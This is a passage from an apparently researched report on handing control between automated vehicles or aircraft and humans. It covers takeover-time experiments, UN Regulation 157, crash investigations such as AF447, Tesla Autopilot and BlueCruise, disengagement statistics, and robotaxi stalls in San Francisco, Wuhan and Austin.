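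The main recommendation from Delft has a similar problem. Liang and colleagues concluded that drivers do best with about five to six seconds left after they resume control. But every request in their experiment came seven seconds before the wreck, so only drivers who took over within about two seconds had that much time left. These drivers may have done well because they were alert or skilled, and giving a slow driver three more seconds might not produce the same result. An experiment would have to assign different warning times at random to show whether the remaining time or the drivers' own ability made the difference.

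### Slow drivers and the ten-second rule

Crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and an average can hide them. The older readers took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.84 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side, and a log-normal curve is a standard way to model them. On a log-normal curve with this mean and standard deviation, about one takeover in 80 would last more than ten seconds, compared with about one in 1,000 on a symmetrical bell curve.

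These drivers were in no hurry, so the same people would probably respond faster to an urgent request. Liang and colleagues' review includes an experiment at 100 km/h in which drivers had ten seconds to take over. The median driver took 3.5 seconds and the slowest took 6.7. Ten seconds looks comfortable for most awake, warned participants, but we can infer little from this about a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers whose eyes were closed before the request took 1.19 seconds longer on average than drivers who stayed alert and did no other task. However, this estimate rests on five experiments at most, and it is easier to recover from closing your eyes on instruction than from real sleep. Zhang and colleagues also warn that crashes may come from responses so rare that an ordinary experiment would never record one.

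*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, also uses a ten-second period. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, known in the regulation as a "transition demand", the car must begin an automatic stop, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand begins. Within the first four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration.

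The rule requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for an unresponsive driver before it starts to stop, but it does not guarantee ten seconds' notice before a hazard. How early the request comes depends on the event. If automated driving is due to end at a known point, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to wait for the driver and still come to a standstill before that point. At a constant 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's normal upper target for such a stop, takes another 163 metres. The request would therefore have to come at least 524 metres before the exit, unless the car slows down while it waits.

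Roadworks count as an unplanned event, so the car must request a takeover as soon as it detects them. If it detects a closed lane 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, the driver has about 5.5 seconds rather than ten, which is less than the seven seconds in the Delft experiment. The driver is protected in this case because the system must keep driving while it waits for them to take over. It must be able to stop before a blocked lane. If a collision is imminent, it must brake hard or swerve, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed.

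This makes the regulation safer than a bare ten-second countdown, but also makes direct comparison with the experiments misleading. In the time-budget experiment by Gomaa and colleagues, automated driving ended after 4, 8 or 12 seconds, whether or not the driver had responded. A car that follows the regulation should still be steering and braking at that point.

The regulation does less to protect a driver who responds too quickly. After the system asks the driver to take over, it can switch off once they are holding the wheel and a camera or similar sensor confirms that they are paying attention, for instance by looking mainly at the road. A driver could meet both conditions after two seconds, long before working out which lane is open. The experiments suggest that this driver deserves as much concern as one who takes eight seconds, because hurried takeovers are often rough.

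The regulation relies on monitoring to catch drowsy drivers. If the system hasn't detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, it must warn the driver. If the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. With the ten-second wait included, nearly a minute could pass between a driver falling asleep and the car starting to stop. That delay may be acceptable while the automation is working well, since the car is still driving itself, but it would be far too long if the automation had failed.

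Drivers may not get the ten seconds after a severe fault in the vehicle or the driving system, because the car may begin its automatic stop at once. The regulation allows for the car being unable to meet the other requirements in this case, but it must still aim for a safe handover. Experiments give a small indication of how much harder it is for drivers when the automation gives no alert. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who received no request took an average of 0.58 seconds longer to respond to a hazard than drivers who did. That average again leaves out anyone who never noticed the hazard.

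The ten-second rule appears to be unchanged. Regulators have adopted four supplements to this version of the regulation, and the latest took effect on 11 January 2026, according to the Italian Ministry of Infrastructure and Transport's *Supplemento 4 alla Serie 01 di Emendamenti al Regolamento 157* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), a page that tracks the changes, summarizes them as covering matters such as lane changes and electrical interference. Neither these summaries nor the proposals it lists from April and May 2026 mention the ten seconds. In a notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) also gave countries six months to object to a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving. The draft will pass unless more than a fifth of them object.

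### Would the same drivers cope on the road?

People in these experiments know that something is going to happen. The Delft drivers had nine takeover requests in one session, each within a minute of the automation starting. A car's owner might go months without a request and then get one at the end of a long drive. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over, and about half a second faster when they could see the request coming. Of the 129 experiments they analysed, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so many of the averages include practised responses.

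Simulators pose no real danger, which could bias the results either way. Drivers who can't get hurt have less reason to hurry, which would make simulator times too long. They may also be calmer than someone approaching an actual wreck at 100 km/h, and so steer better. Neither effect can be corrected with a simple multiplier. The direction of a difference between conditions is more reliable than the exact times. For example, if holding a phone slows people in a simulator, it probably slows them in a car too.

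Soares and colleagues note that many experimenters recruited whichever volunteers were convenient. University simulators tend to attract students, while companies with more realistic machines tend to test middle-aged people, so a difference between simulators can look like a difference between ages, or the reverse. Soares and colleagues also found that drivers took over faster and crashed less in simpler experiments, which had no secondary tasks and used less realistic simulators. An estimate based mainly on such experiments would make handoffs look safer than they are.

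Small samples make it harder to compare crash rates than takeover times. Many of the experiments had about 20 participants, enough to notice that one group responds a second later than another. But if 20 drivers each take over once and nobody crashes, the true crash rate could be as high as 14%, using a 95% confidence limit. Researchers would need roughly 900 takeovers in each group to distinguish reliably between the 4% and 7% crash rates in the earlier worked example. They would need more if each person contributed several takeovers, since a driver who crashes once may be more likely to crash again.

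A larger sample still wouldn't measure A(*s*), the harm if the system carries on, which is the other half of the decision. In a typical trial, the experimenters decide in advance that the automation can't deal with the wreck, then measure how well people do. This can show that drivers do better with ten seconds to take over than with four, but not whether the software should have kept control and braked, because nobody tests that alternative on the same hazard.

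Gomaa and colleagues came close to such a comparison in a second experiment, on where to display the takeover request. If the driver did not take over, the simulated car braked to a stop on its own, for instance 30 metres before a construction site. The researchers recorded these cases with a reaction time of −2, a code for a driver who had not responded, although the car had stopped short of the hazard.

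## Crash investigations and records of control returned to a person

Crash recorders show what happened when real automation stopped and an unprepared person had to take over. Investigators can sometimes also work out whether the automation would have done better by continuing, a comparison that simulator experiments rarely make.

### Four minutes to recover

On 31 May 2009, Air France flight 447 took off from Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. A few hours later, over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure the plane's airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots had to fly the plane by hand.

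The pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost control and the plane stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the events from the flight recorders in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
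|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The speed display on the left side is correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins; the copilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 10 s | The copilot flying pushes the nose down; the warning starts again |
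| 4 min 23 s | The plane hits the sea |

The copilots had 46 seconds before the continuous warning began, more than four times the ten seconds in the UN rules for cars. Just before the warning, the plane was almost back under control, with its nose only about 6 degrees up. But the copilots were flying in cloud at night with speed displays that disagreed, while a driver who looks up from a phone can see the wreck ahead.

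The stall warning also misled the pilots. It stopped after 54 seconds, when the measured speeds became invalid, even though the plane was by then falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so he could easily have concluded that he was making things worse.

The flight control system worked as designed, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. It rejected the bad readings, disengaged the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode that gave the copilots less protection against dangerous manoeuvres when they most needed it.

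It is less clear how well their training had prepared them. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* summarizes the BEA as finding that neither copilot had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude or with questionable airspeed readings. The claim about airspeed readings seems too strong, because the BEA lists a simulator exercise on doubtful airspeed for all three pilots in the 2008–2009 training season, and the copilot at the controls attended that training four months before the crash. They had probably not practised the exercise at cruising altitude. Even if they had, a single session is much less than the repeated practice that Bainbridge recommended for rare emergencies.

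The autopilot was probably right to stop using the readings. The left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and an autopilot acting on the lower figure could have put the plane into a dive. But that display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and all three displays agreed about a minute after the disconnection. A system that held the nose angle and thrust steady for that minute might have done much better than the copilots, though nobody in the cockpit could have known at the time how soon the readings would recover.

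The crew was flying the plane by hand when it crashed. The BEA's list of causes includes the copilots' inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognize the stall, but the agency does not assign blame. A French court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023 because it found errors but no certain causal link to the crash. In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). The court held the companies solely responsible. It said they could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known risks such as icing and inadequate training, as Airways reported in *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*.

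### A few seconds to steer

In October 2021, the software on a Pony.ai test car shut down, and within 2.5 seconds the car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. In experiments where drivers had to take over urgently, they needed 2.25 seconds on average to resume control, so a typical driver would have had at most a quarter of a second left to steer. There may not have been a driver on board, since California later restored the company's permit on the condition that it use a driver.

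This is a very clear case against disengaging. The car was not lost, and if the software had ignored the trivial rounding discrepancy, the car would almost certainly have steered past the divider. Checking whether a car has lost track of its location is sensible, but the software responded to a failed check by shutting down while the car was moving. If it had kept steering while it slowed to a stop, the false alarm would probably have caused only a short delay.

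California revoked Pony.ai's permit soon after the crash, according to the California State Assembly. NHTSA handled the fault through a recall of three vehicles and accepted the company's corrected code as the remedy.

A fatal crash in China in March 2025 closely resembled the roadworks case at the start of this discussion of handoffs. Three university students were travelling at night in a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reported that the car's assisted-driving feature was engaged at 116 km/h on an expressway. Fortune (2025) reported that the feature had already issued alerts because the driver apparently wasn't holding the wheel.

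Roadworks had closed the car's side of the expressway and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. By Xiaomi's account, which Zhitong Finance summarized in *Xiaomi (01810) announces details of the "SU7 high-speed collision and explosion accident"*, the car detected an obstacle, alerted the driver and began to slow down. About a second later the driver took over, kept slowing and steered. Within seconds the car hit concrete at about 97 km/h, the speed given in Yicai's *Xiaomi Auto Denies Claims 'Spontaneous Combustion' Caused Fire in Fatal SU7 Car Crash*. It caught fire, and all three students died.

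This driver took over in one second, faster than most of the averages from the experiments. Judged by takeover time alone, the driver would look excellent, but slowing from 116 to 97 km/h removes only about 30% of a car's kinetic energy.

Xiaomi's figures also allow a rough estimate of what harder braking could have done. If the car slowed steadily and the alert came three seconds before impact, the car was about 90 metres from the concrete at that point. Emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 65 metres. If the alert came only two seconds before impact, the same braking would still have cut the impact speed to about 35 km/h. The estimate doesn't show whether the software could have identified the obstacle confidently enough to brake that hard. It suggests that the second or two spent transferring control used up much of the distance available for braking,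 and that the car should have been braking as hard as it could throughout.

Authorities in Tongling, where the crash happened, set up a special investigation team, according to Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. The team does not appear to have published any findings. The closest thing to an official judgement on the software is a recall of 116,887 SU7s in September 2025, which did not establish what caused the crash. According to the OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs Due to AI Driving Assist Safety Risk* (2025), the highway assistance might fail to recognize or respond adequately to extreme situations, and Xiaomi planned to fix it with a software update.

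By July 2025 the crash had led Chinese regulators to finalize stricter safety rules for driver assistance, according to the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). Some reports said the SU7's doors had also failed to open in Tongling, and in October 2025 another SU7's doors failed after a crash and its driver burned to death, according to Caixin Global's *Fatal Xiaomi EV Crash Raises Questions Over Door Handle Safety* (2026). In January 2026 China approved rules requiring every door to have a mechanical handle that works without power. New models must comply by 2027 and existing ones by 2029, according to VOI's *Results of Investigation of Xiaomi Car Fire in China*. The door rules may save people after a crash, but they don't address late handoffs of control to the driver.

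### Less than a second

In the United States, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road while using it. In June 2022 the agency widened the investigation under the number EA22-002.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 crashes at emergency or roadwork scenes. The crashes injured 15 people and killed one. On average, Autopilot "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact." A collision warning sounded just before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half.

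A driver can't do much with less than a second. But in the crashes with video, an attentive driver could have seen the emergency or roadwork scene for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

All 11 drivers had their hands on the wheel, which Autopilot checked for. In nine of the cars, it gave no alert about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, and in four of those it gave none at all during that use of Autopilot. The drivers did what Autopilot checked for, but they failed to notice obstacles such as a parked fire engine, which it relied on them to do.

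NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It excluded 489, for instance because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of those 211 crashes.

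| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. NHTSA could determine how the driver responded in 135 crashes. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

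These figures cover only drivers who crashed, so the 82% can't be used to estimate how often Level 2 drivers fail to respond. It does show that when the arrangement fails, the usual problem is that the driver was not watching. Without an alert, a few more seconds of visibility may not help such a driver.

NHTSA also identified crashes in which the driver switched off automatic steering, apparently without realizing it. If the driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but Autopilot's cruise control kept the car moving. This could leave nobody steering while the driver thought the software still was. NHTSA's detailed analysis includes 55 such crashes, 43 of them less than five seconds after the driver turned the wheel. The other companies' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centering when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically.

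In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, to improve the driver warnings and reduce driver confusion. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the agency's investigation, described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. On the same day, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

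### Did Autopilot quit to avoid blame?

The finding about the last second led to a popular theory that Autopilot switches itself off before a crash so that Tesla can blame the driver. The news site Futurism made the weaker argument that the finding cast doubt on crash reports that had seemed to clear the software.

The average doesn't show why Autopilot stopped in any of the 16 crashes. Drivers can end it by braking or turning the wheel, so a driver who looks up at the last moment and brakes will leave a record of Autopilot ending less than a second before impact. NHTSA's later analysis suggests that late braking was common, although its 82% figure also includes drivers who never braked. Emergency braking, which intervened in about half of the 16 crashes, may also have ended Autopilot. In other cases the software may have disengaged because it detected a situation it could not handle. That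 would be a badly timed handoff, but it would not show a motive either.

Tesla had little formal responsibility to escape by having Autopilot switch off just before a crash, because the driver of a Level 2 system is responsible whether or not it is on. The late shutoffs also didn't keep the crashes out of NHTSA's investigation, which counted all 16. Whether other statistics include such a crash depends on how long before impact their compilers check for active automation.

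A late abort could still help a company's public image. A spokesperson could truthfully say that the software was off at impact, and many people would conclude that it had nothing to do with the crash. Futurism was right to be suspicious of such statements. But establishing that Tesla designed Autopilot to quit for this reason would require the code that triggers the abort, internal documents about its purpose, or at least the recorded cause of the abort in each crash. The published average is compatible with an innocent explanation for all 16 crashes.

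The motive made no difference to the people in the fire engine's path. By the last second, a person could hardly have avoided the crash, whoever was in control. The chance to prevent it came earlier, while the software was still driving and the driver had several seconds to see the scene.

### Crashes without a handoff

Software can also fail by staying in control. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two such crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). Both involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Neither the software nor the driver braked or steered away before impact.

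The first crash happened in San Antonio in February 2024. The Ford hit a Honda stopped in the center lane at about 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just swerved around it.

The Ford alerted its driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Both alerts sounded because a camera detected that he was looking away, and they would have sounded even on an empty road. There is no evidence that the car warned him about the Honda. He recalled no alerts, and the NTSB found that the collision warning system did not engage. However, the evidence is incomplete because the module that should have recorded the system's detections and warnings saved no data about the crash.

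In the last five seconds, the driver was mostly looking at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He looked at it for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time and glanced at the road in between. The monitoring software classed him as attentive throughout. It issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road, the length of his final one, was enough to restart the count.

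The second crash came eight days later in Philadelphia, at 3:16 a.m. The Ford was travelling at about 116 km/h through roadworks where the limit was 72 km/h (45 mph). It hit a car whose driver had stopped to help a broken-down vehicle, and the drivers of both stationary cars died. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. Twenty-six seconds before impact, the car alerted her to look at the road. After that, the camera classed her as watching the road, because she was apparently holding the phone above the steering wheel.

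The driver in this crash also had little or no warning about the stopped cars. The car's sensors registered the nearer one 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, and emergency braking required 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. The NTSB could not tell whether the warning reached the driver, but it would have come too late to help.

This silence was partly deliberate, because Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph (105 km/h). At those speeds, sensors have to identify obstacles from far away and can mistake a road sign or a bridge for a stopped car. Ford worried that sudden, needless braking would endanger the traffic behind. In terms of the decision rule, Ford was trying to reduce T(*s*), the harm that a cautious act causes to third parties.

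That is a legitimate concern, and two crash investigations can't show how many rear-end collisions the design prevented. But the design relied on drivers to notice stationary cars in the same conditions in which the software would ignore them. The owner's manual warned about the cruise control's limits in general but did not mention this one. From September 2029, US rules are due to require emergency braking on most new cars that can avoid a stationary car at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and at least activates at up to 90 mph.

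The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise, with alcohol as a further factor in Philadelphia. It listed the software's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and Ford's failure to limit the car's speed as a contributing factor in Philadelphia. The software stayed in control until impact, but the investigators still assigned the main failure to the driver. This is another reason to doubt that a Level 2 system needs to disengage for the driver to be blamed.

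Ford learned of the first crash after two weeks, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the second after a month, when NTSB investigators called. In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of serious crashes and to record driver alerts and system faults. Without such records, investigators may be unable to tell whether a driver ignored a warning or never received it.

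### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing automated cars to file disengagement reports every year. For a time, these reports seemed to be a way to count the handoffs that crash investigations leave out.

The legal definition covered any deactivation of the automated mode that happened because the technology had detected a failure or because safety required it, usually when the test driver had to take immediate control. Two careful drivers could disagree about whether safety had required a deactivation, and so about whether it counted. The definition also did not account for severity, so Pony.ai's shutdown before the divider and a driver's harmless touch of the brake near a cyclist could each add one to the total.

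The last report covers December 2024 to November 2025. Companies drove more than nine million test miles in that period, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), and nearly half of those miles were driverless. The DMV, which publishes the reports, warned that they "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies." Each company chose its own roads and conditions, so a company testing in central San Francisco could look worse than one testing on quiet suburban streets, even with better software.

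Comparing one company's disengagement counts across years is hardly more reliable than comparing different companies. In an invented example, a company drives 100,000 miles on city streets in one year and reports 100 disengagements and no crashes. The next year it drives the same distance and reports 60 disengagements. At least three different changes could explain the drop.

| What changed | Disengagements | Crashes |
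|---|---|---|
| The software now handles 40 of the 100 situations by itself | 60 | 0 |
| The company moves half its miles to highways, where disengagements are a fifth as common | 60 | 0 |
| Test drivers stop intervening in the 40 situations that worry them least, and misjudge two | 60 | 2 |

The software has improved only in the first row. In the second row, it performs the same as before, with 50 disengagements in 50,000 city miles and 10 in 50,000 highway miles. In the third row, the company's cars have become more dangerous even though its published figure has improved by 40%.

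The third row is the most worrying because publishing the count could encourage it. A test driver whose employer wants a lower count has a reason to wait a little longer before taking over. Most of the time the software will handle the situation, and the driver will seem to have been right to wait. When it doesn't, the driver will have less time to act, so the handoffs that remain may be later and more dangerous.

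Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the mix of roads, the instructions given to the drivers, and what the software would have done if the drivers had not stepped in. Companies did report the circumstances and locations of disengagements, which helps with the roads. What the software would have done is much harder to establish. A company can replay an event in a simulator, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts what other people on the road would have done.

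The reports also left out most of the driving that affected the public. They covered only testing, so a company with a deployment permit did not have to report disengagements from its commercial service. The robotaxi company Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. If a company moved its most reliable cars into commercial service and kept testing its experimental ones, its published disengagement rate would get worse as its technology improved. The rules also did not cover Level 2 systems, so a handoff like the one in the Xiaomi crash would not have appeared in the reports.

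## Driverless cars that stop or brake: who bears the risk

A driverless taxi usually stops when its software can't tell what to do. Stopping often makes its passengers safer, but it can shift the risk onto people outside the car.

### How a driverless car comes to a stop

When a Waymo robotaxi cannot determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote operations team. The team replies with advice on the safest action (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and the car normally then continues. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that automated cars generally stop and request help in such situations.

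If a helper answers within a few seconds, other drivers may not notice the car's pause. If the car can't continue the trip, its software should bring it to a minimal risk condition, preferably off the road. If a fault is too serious for that, the car needs a simpler backup that brings it to a controlled stop. California now requires companies to describe both the minimal risk condition and the backup, according to the California State Assembly.

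It is less clear what a car should do while it waits for advice. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a true Level 4 car would keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while waiting. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. A car that stands in traffic until a helper replies depends on that person much as a Level 3 car depends on its driver.

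Stopping protects passengers best in slow traffic. At an intersection with no working signals, a car that waits avoids a collision with cross traffic, and anyone who hits it from behind will probably be going slowly. But the drivers behind may have to pass it in the oncoming lane, and a fire engine may not fit past at all. On an expressway, stopping endangers the passengers too.

People can also exploit a predictable stop. In 2023, activists immobilized driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

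### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, and for the first few hours the blackout was not a serious problem.

Waymo's software sometimes asked a remote helper to confirm that a car should cross at a dark traffic signal. As the blackout continued into the evening, the cars met more dark signals and sent more requests, according to The Voice of San Francisco's account of a city hearing. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. The cars stood still while they waited, in some cases in intersections.

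Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, roughly once for every four or five dark signals they crossed, although not every stop was necessarily at a signal. Many cars must have stopped more than once, because Waymo did not have 1,500 cars in the city. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Smith noticed in images from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others.

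Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo counted 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve, and first responders moved two cars.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company clear its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Taking the cars off the streets was also cautious, but it was much better than having them wait in an intersection, and it would have helped more a few hours earlier.

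In January, a Waymo representative told state regulators that the company's cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" but declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The number of stops, 1,593, has since come out, but at the city hearing in March the company would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic that night. The duration remains unknown, and the count would not distinguish a two-minute blockage from an hour-long one.

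On an ordinary day, the confirmation check was probably sensible. It delayed one car by a few seconds, and a helper might notice that the software had misjudged an intersection. Waymo introduced it "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars on the road. But each check takes longer when more cars are waiting for a helper, and the software seems to have kept requesting checks as if helpers could always respond immediately. By March, Waymo employed 70 remote helpers for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43 cars even if every helper worked at the same time.

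Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. I put more of the blame on the software, because a rule for requesting help should account for how long help will take. Waymo's main remedy, which supports this view, was to update the whole fleet with information about regional power outages so that the cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively". The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

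The update moves some risk back onto Waymo's own record. If a car crosses without a check and another car hits it, Waymo has a crash to report, but a car that waits and delays an ambulance adds nothing to the crash count. The update is probably an improvement, but the evidence for that is thin. Waymo told the hearing that its cars had crossed the 7,000 dark intersections without incident, but zero crashes in 7,000 crossings is compatible with a true crash rate as high as about one in 2,300. Helpers had confirmed some of those crossings, so the total doesn't show how safely the software crosses without help.

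A backlog may not be the whole explanation. Several experts told Axios soon afterwards that they suspected the blackout had interrupted the cellular service that connects the cars to their helpers. Smith also suggested that the cars might have rejected the helpers' recommendations, or that Waymo might have been sorting and assigning requests badly. Waymo's later account supports the backlog explanation, but the other possibilities matter for the next emergency because hiring more helpers would not fix a lost signal.

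Since July 2026, California has required driverless car companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. That should help a dispatcher get a stalled car moved, but only after the car has blocked the street.

### The failure in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan in central China. Police began receiving reports of blocked roads at 8:57 p.m. and later blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but videos online showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

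In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer his calls. About half an hour later, the car played a recorded message attributing the stop to a "network issue". He could have opened the doors, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing close by. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The trip should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

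Robotaxis stopped in traffic in both cities, but for different reasons. In San Francisco, the cars could often have crossed the intersection but stopped to wait for confirmation. In Wuhan, they seem to have stopped because something they all depended on had failed, and there is no sign that they were responding to anything on the road. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems, and that ideally the cars should have been able to pull over.

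Waymo's remedy of making cars more willing to proceed at dark signals would not have helped in Wuhan, because it does nothing for a car that stops whenever it loses its connection. That car needs a fallback it can carry out alone, such as driving to the next safe place to park. If Zhu is right that the driving software still worked, the Wuhan cars could probably have reached the roadside, and by Smith's standard their stops in traffic lanes were failures of the driving system. Baidu had still not commented on the cause four weeks later.

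The Chinese government responded much more forcefully than California. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the industry ministry and other agencies had stopped issuing new licenses for Level 4 cars and told local governments to tighten safety reviews. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets or expand into new cities. The halt also applied to Baidu's competitors, whose cars had not failed. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. But the halt very probably happened, because AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review* later reported that some cities were issuing permits again.

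### Cars in the way of ambulances

On 1 March 2026, a gunman in a nightlife district of Austin, Texas, killed three people and injured 15. A Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger nearby stopped across the street and blocked an ambulance, whose driver had to look for another route. A police officer moved the car into a parking garage within two minutes of reaching it, according to The Texas Tribune.

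Captain Christa Stedman, spokesperson for Austin's emergency medical service, confirmed to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* that the car had briefly interfered with one ambulance, but said the officer had resolved the problem "without a significant impact to patient care". Many people who saw the widely shared video of the blocked ambulance will have assumed that the delay cost lives, but the service was in the best position to know, and I have seen nothing that contradicts it.

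The stop still forced a police officer at a mass shooting to spend time moving the taxi. The quick recovery depended on preparation. Austin had trained its first responders to deal with driverless cars, and a road safety advocate told the Tribune that four years earlier, officers had no way to get into one and move it. In Dallas, where Waymo had just begun operating, emergency officials were still working out their procedures.

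A Waymo car also blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes during a fatal gas explosion in Dallas. A remote dispatcher delayed moving the car by asking for an officer's identification, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion*. This account is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it deserves some caution, and it gives no evidence that the delay made the explosion deadlier. If the account is right, the dispatcher was being cautious. Without some check, anybody could pretend to be a police officer and take control of a robotaxi, but the check should be made before an emergency, for instance by giving dispatch centers a code.

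The US road safety regulator concluded that such cases formed a pattern. In a letter to developers of driverless cars on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) wrote that a car that can't safely interact with first responders "is a danger to the general public." It rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases, called for an immediate fix, and promised meetings by the end of the month to hear the developers' solutions. No developer appears to have published a reply. Waymo had said after the Austin shooting that it appreciated first responders and remained "committed to continuous learning", but this didn't address the letter's specific complaints.

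NHTSA's letter covers two problems that need different solutions. Some cars blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others drove into active emergency scenes, or failed to recognize flares, smoke and traffic cones. A car that hesitates in front of an ambulance may have detected it but been unable to determine a path out of the way, whereas driving past flares into a fire scene means the car was not cautious enough or did not detect the scene at all.

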